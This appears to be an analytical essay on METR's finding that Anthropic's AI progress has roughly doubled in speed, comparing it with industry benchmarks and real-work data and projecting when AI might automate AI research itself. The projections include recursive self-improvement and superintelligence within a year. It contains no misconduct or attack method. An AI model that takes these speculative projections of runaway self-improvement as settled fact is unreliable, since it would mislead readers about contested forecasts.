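Karthik Tadepalli, an outside economist whose simulations of a software-driven explosion split almost evenly, tried to test METR's result using public scores. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it. His check can help show whether Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but not how much of the acceleration comes from AI, because that evidence is inside the company.

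McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Anthropic then answered part of the question in its IPO filing. According to Rodriguez, the company said there that it had now crossed its threshold, based on its current speed and what it expects from its next models, and that it was still evaluating the implications.

### Anthropic compared with other companies

METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress with the company's own earlier rate, so a slow earlier period would make the speed-up look larger. For example, if the industry's best score rose by 15 points a year throughout, while Anthropic's rose by 10 points a year and later by 19, Anthropic would have sped up 1.9-fold but would be improving only about 1.3 times as fast as the industry. METR lists this among its reasons for caution, because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually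 slow.

Naam had made a similar point about Mythos in the spring. He put Anthropic's scores on Epoch's scale and found that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them, but that progress at the frontier had not accelerated. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison meant much. Mowshowitz agreed with the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the scale had always understated Claude's abilities, so a Claude model suddenly scoring well on it was a real break in the trend.

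Catching up would explain a temporary acceleration, but it explains less once a company is in the lead. METR's data include three Anthropic models better than any the public has seen. But other companies also have unreleased models, and nobody has published a comparison of them. If METR is right and the speed-up is more than catching up, the best score on the public index should start to rise by clearly more than 15 points a year as models like these come out.

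In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared forecasts based on METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and AI can complete only much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October, the length of real research task that OpenAI's AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted.

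Naam's data are strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as a measure of what AI can do in a laboratory. They don't refute METR's report on Anthropic, in which METR claims a doubling only for well-specified tasks. Naam also says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published enough. AI may be improving more slowly at messy work than on tests, in which case the AECI overstates the useful gains. METR also mentions signs that test scores can understate gains, since AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster even as it has begun to solve famous open problems.

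### Whether the acceleration will sustain itself

METR looked for anything that might stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck and concluded that further progress might bring still faster acceleration. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public report.

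Rodriguez's claim that the loop stops only if it hits a bottleneck is too strong. If ideas get harder to find faster than extra research effort can make up for, the growth rate falls even though nothing has run out. Garicano and Imas, also writing in November, found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

Naam calculated in September, before METR's report, that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A crude comparison suggests how METR's figures might change that estimate. At the strength Naam estimated, feedback accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of all progress. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate and AI supplies 0.8 of that 2, AI's share is 40 per cent. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, the share is 18 per cent, which is within Naam's range, and at 3 it is 53 per cent.

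Even 53 per cent is well short of the 100 per cent that a self-sustaining chain would need. The comparison is imperfect, though, because METR estimated how much AI contributes now, while Naam's calculation depends on how much each further improvement would add. Electric light lets a laboratory work at night, but twice as much light wouldn't produce twice as many discoveries. AI's next improvement could likewise add less than its last one, or it could add much more if it let AI take over a step that had been delaying all the others.

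Some forecasts extend the trend in AI's share of the work instead. By Anthropic's ratings, Claude led almost none of the company's AI research at the start of 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended this trend and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that automation might be nearly complete by the end of that year. AI's share can't rise above 100 per cent, and companies usually automate the easiest work first, so the last part could take much longer than in Todd's projection.

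Hinton, Bengio and scientists from the AI laboratories were more cautious in a joint paper published in September, before METR's report. They described some tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. A simple calculation gives a similar date. Going from 16 hours to 500 hours, roughly three months of full-time work, takes about five doublings. If each doubling takes four months and real projects behave like METR's tasks, a model would complete projects of that length with 50 per cent success around the end of 2027 and with 80 per cent success in autumn 2028. Naam's data suggest that real projects have not behaved like METR's tasks so far.

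METR's finding has changed some experts' minds. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. These forecasts assume that the speed-up will keep growing. Rodriguez says this could mean that two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks.

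Her series is the same as Solomonoff's timetable. The table compares it with two other ways Anthropic's progress could continue. Each row covers progress that would have taken two years at the old rate.

| Stretch of progress | Speed-up stays at 2 | Speed-up levels off at 3 | Speed-up keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year to October 2026 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Next | 12 months | 9.6 months | 6 months |
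| After that | 12 months | 8.7 months | 3 months |
| After that | 12 months | 8.3 months | 1.5 months |

In the last column, the remaining stretches add up to 12 months, so progress would become infinite in October 2027. In the middle column, progress keeps accelerating for years but never becomes infinite. METR's figure of 1.9 compares only two periods, so it fits all three columns equally well. METR also saw evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further, which would count against the first column but can't show whether the rise will level off or continue. The confidence interval for a full year of scores ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so another six months of scores might reveal a speed-up that keeps doubling, but could hardly distinguish one that stays at 2 from one that is slowly rising towards 3.
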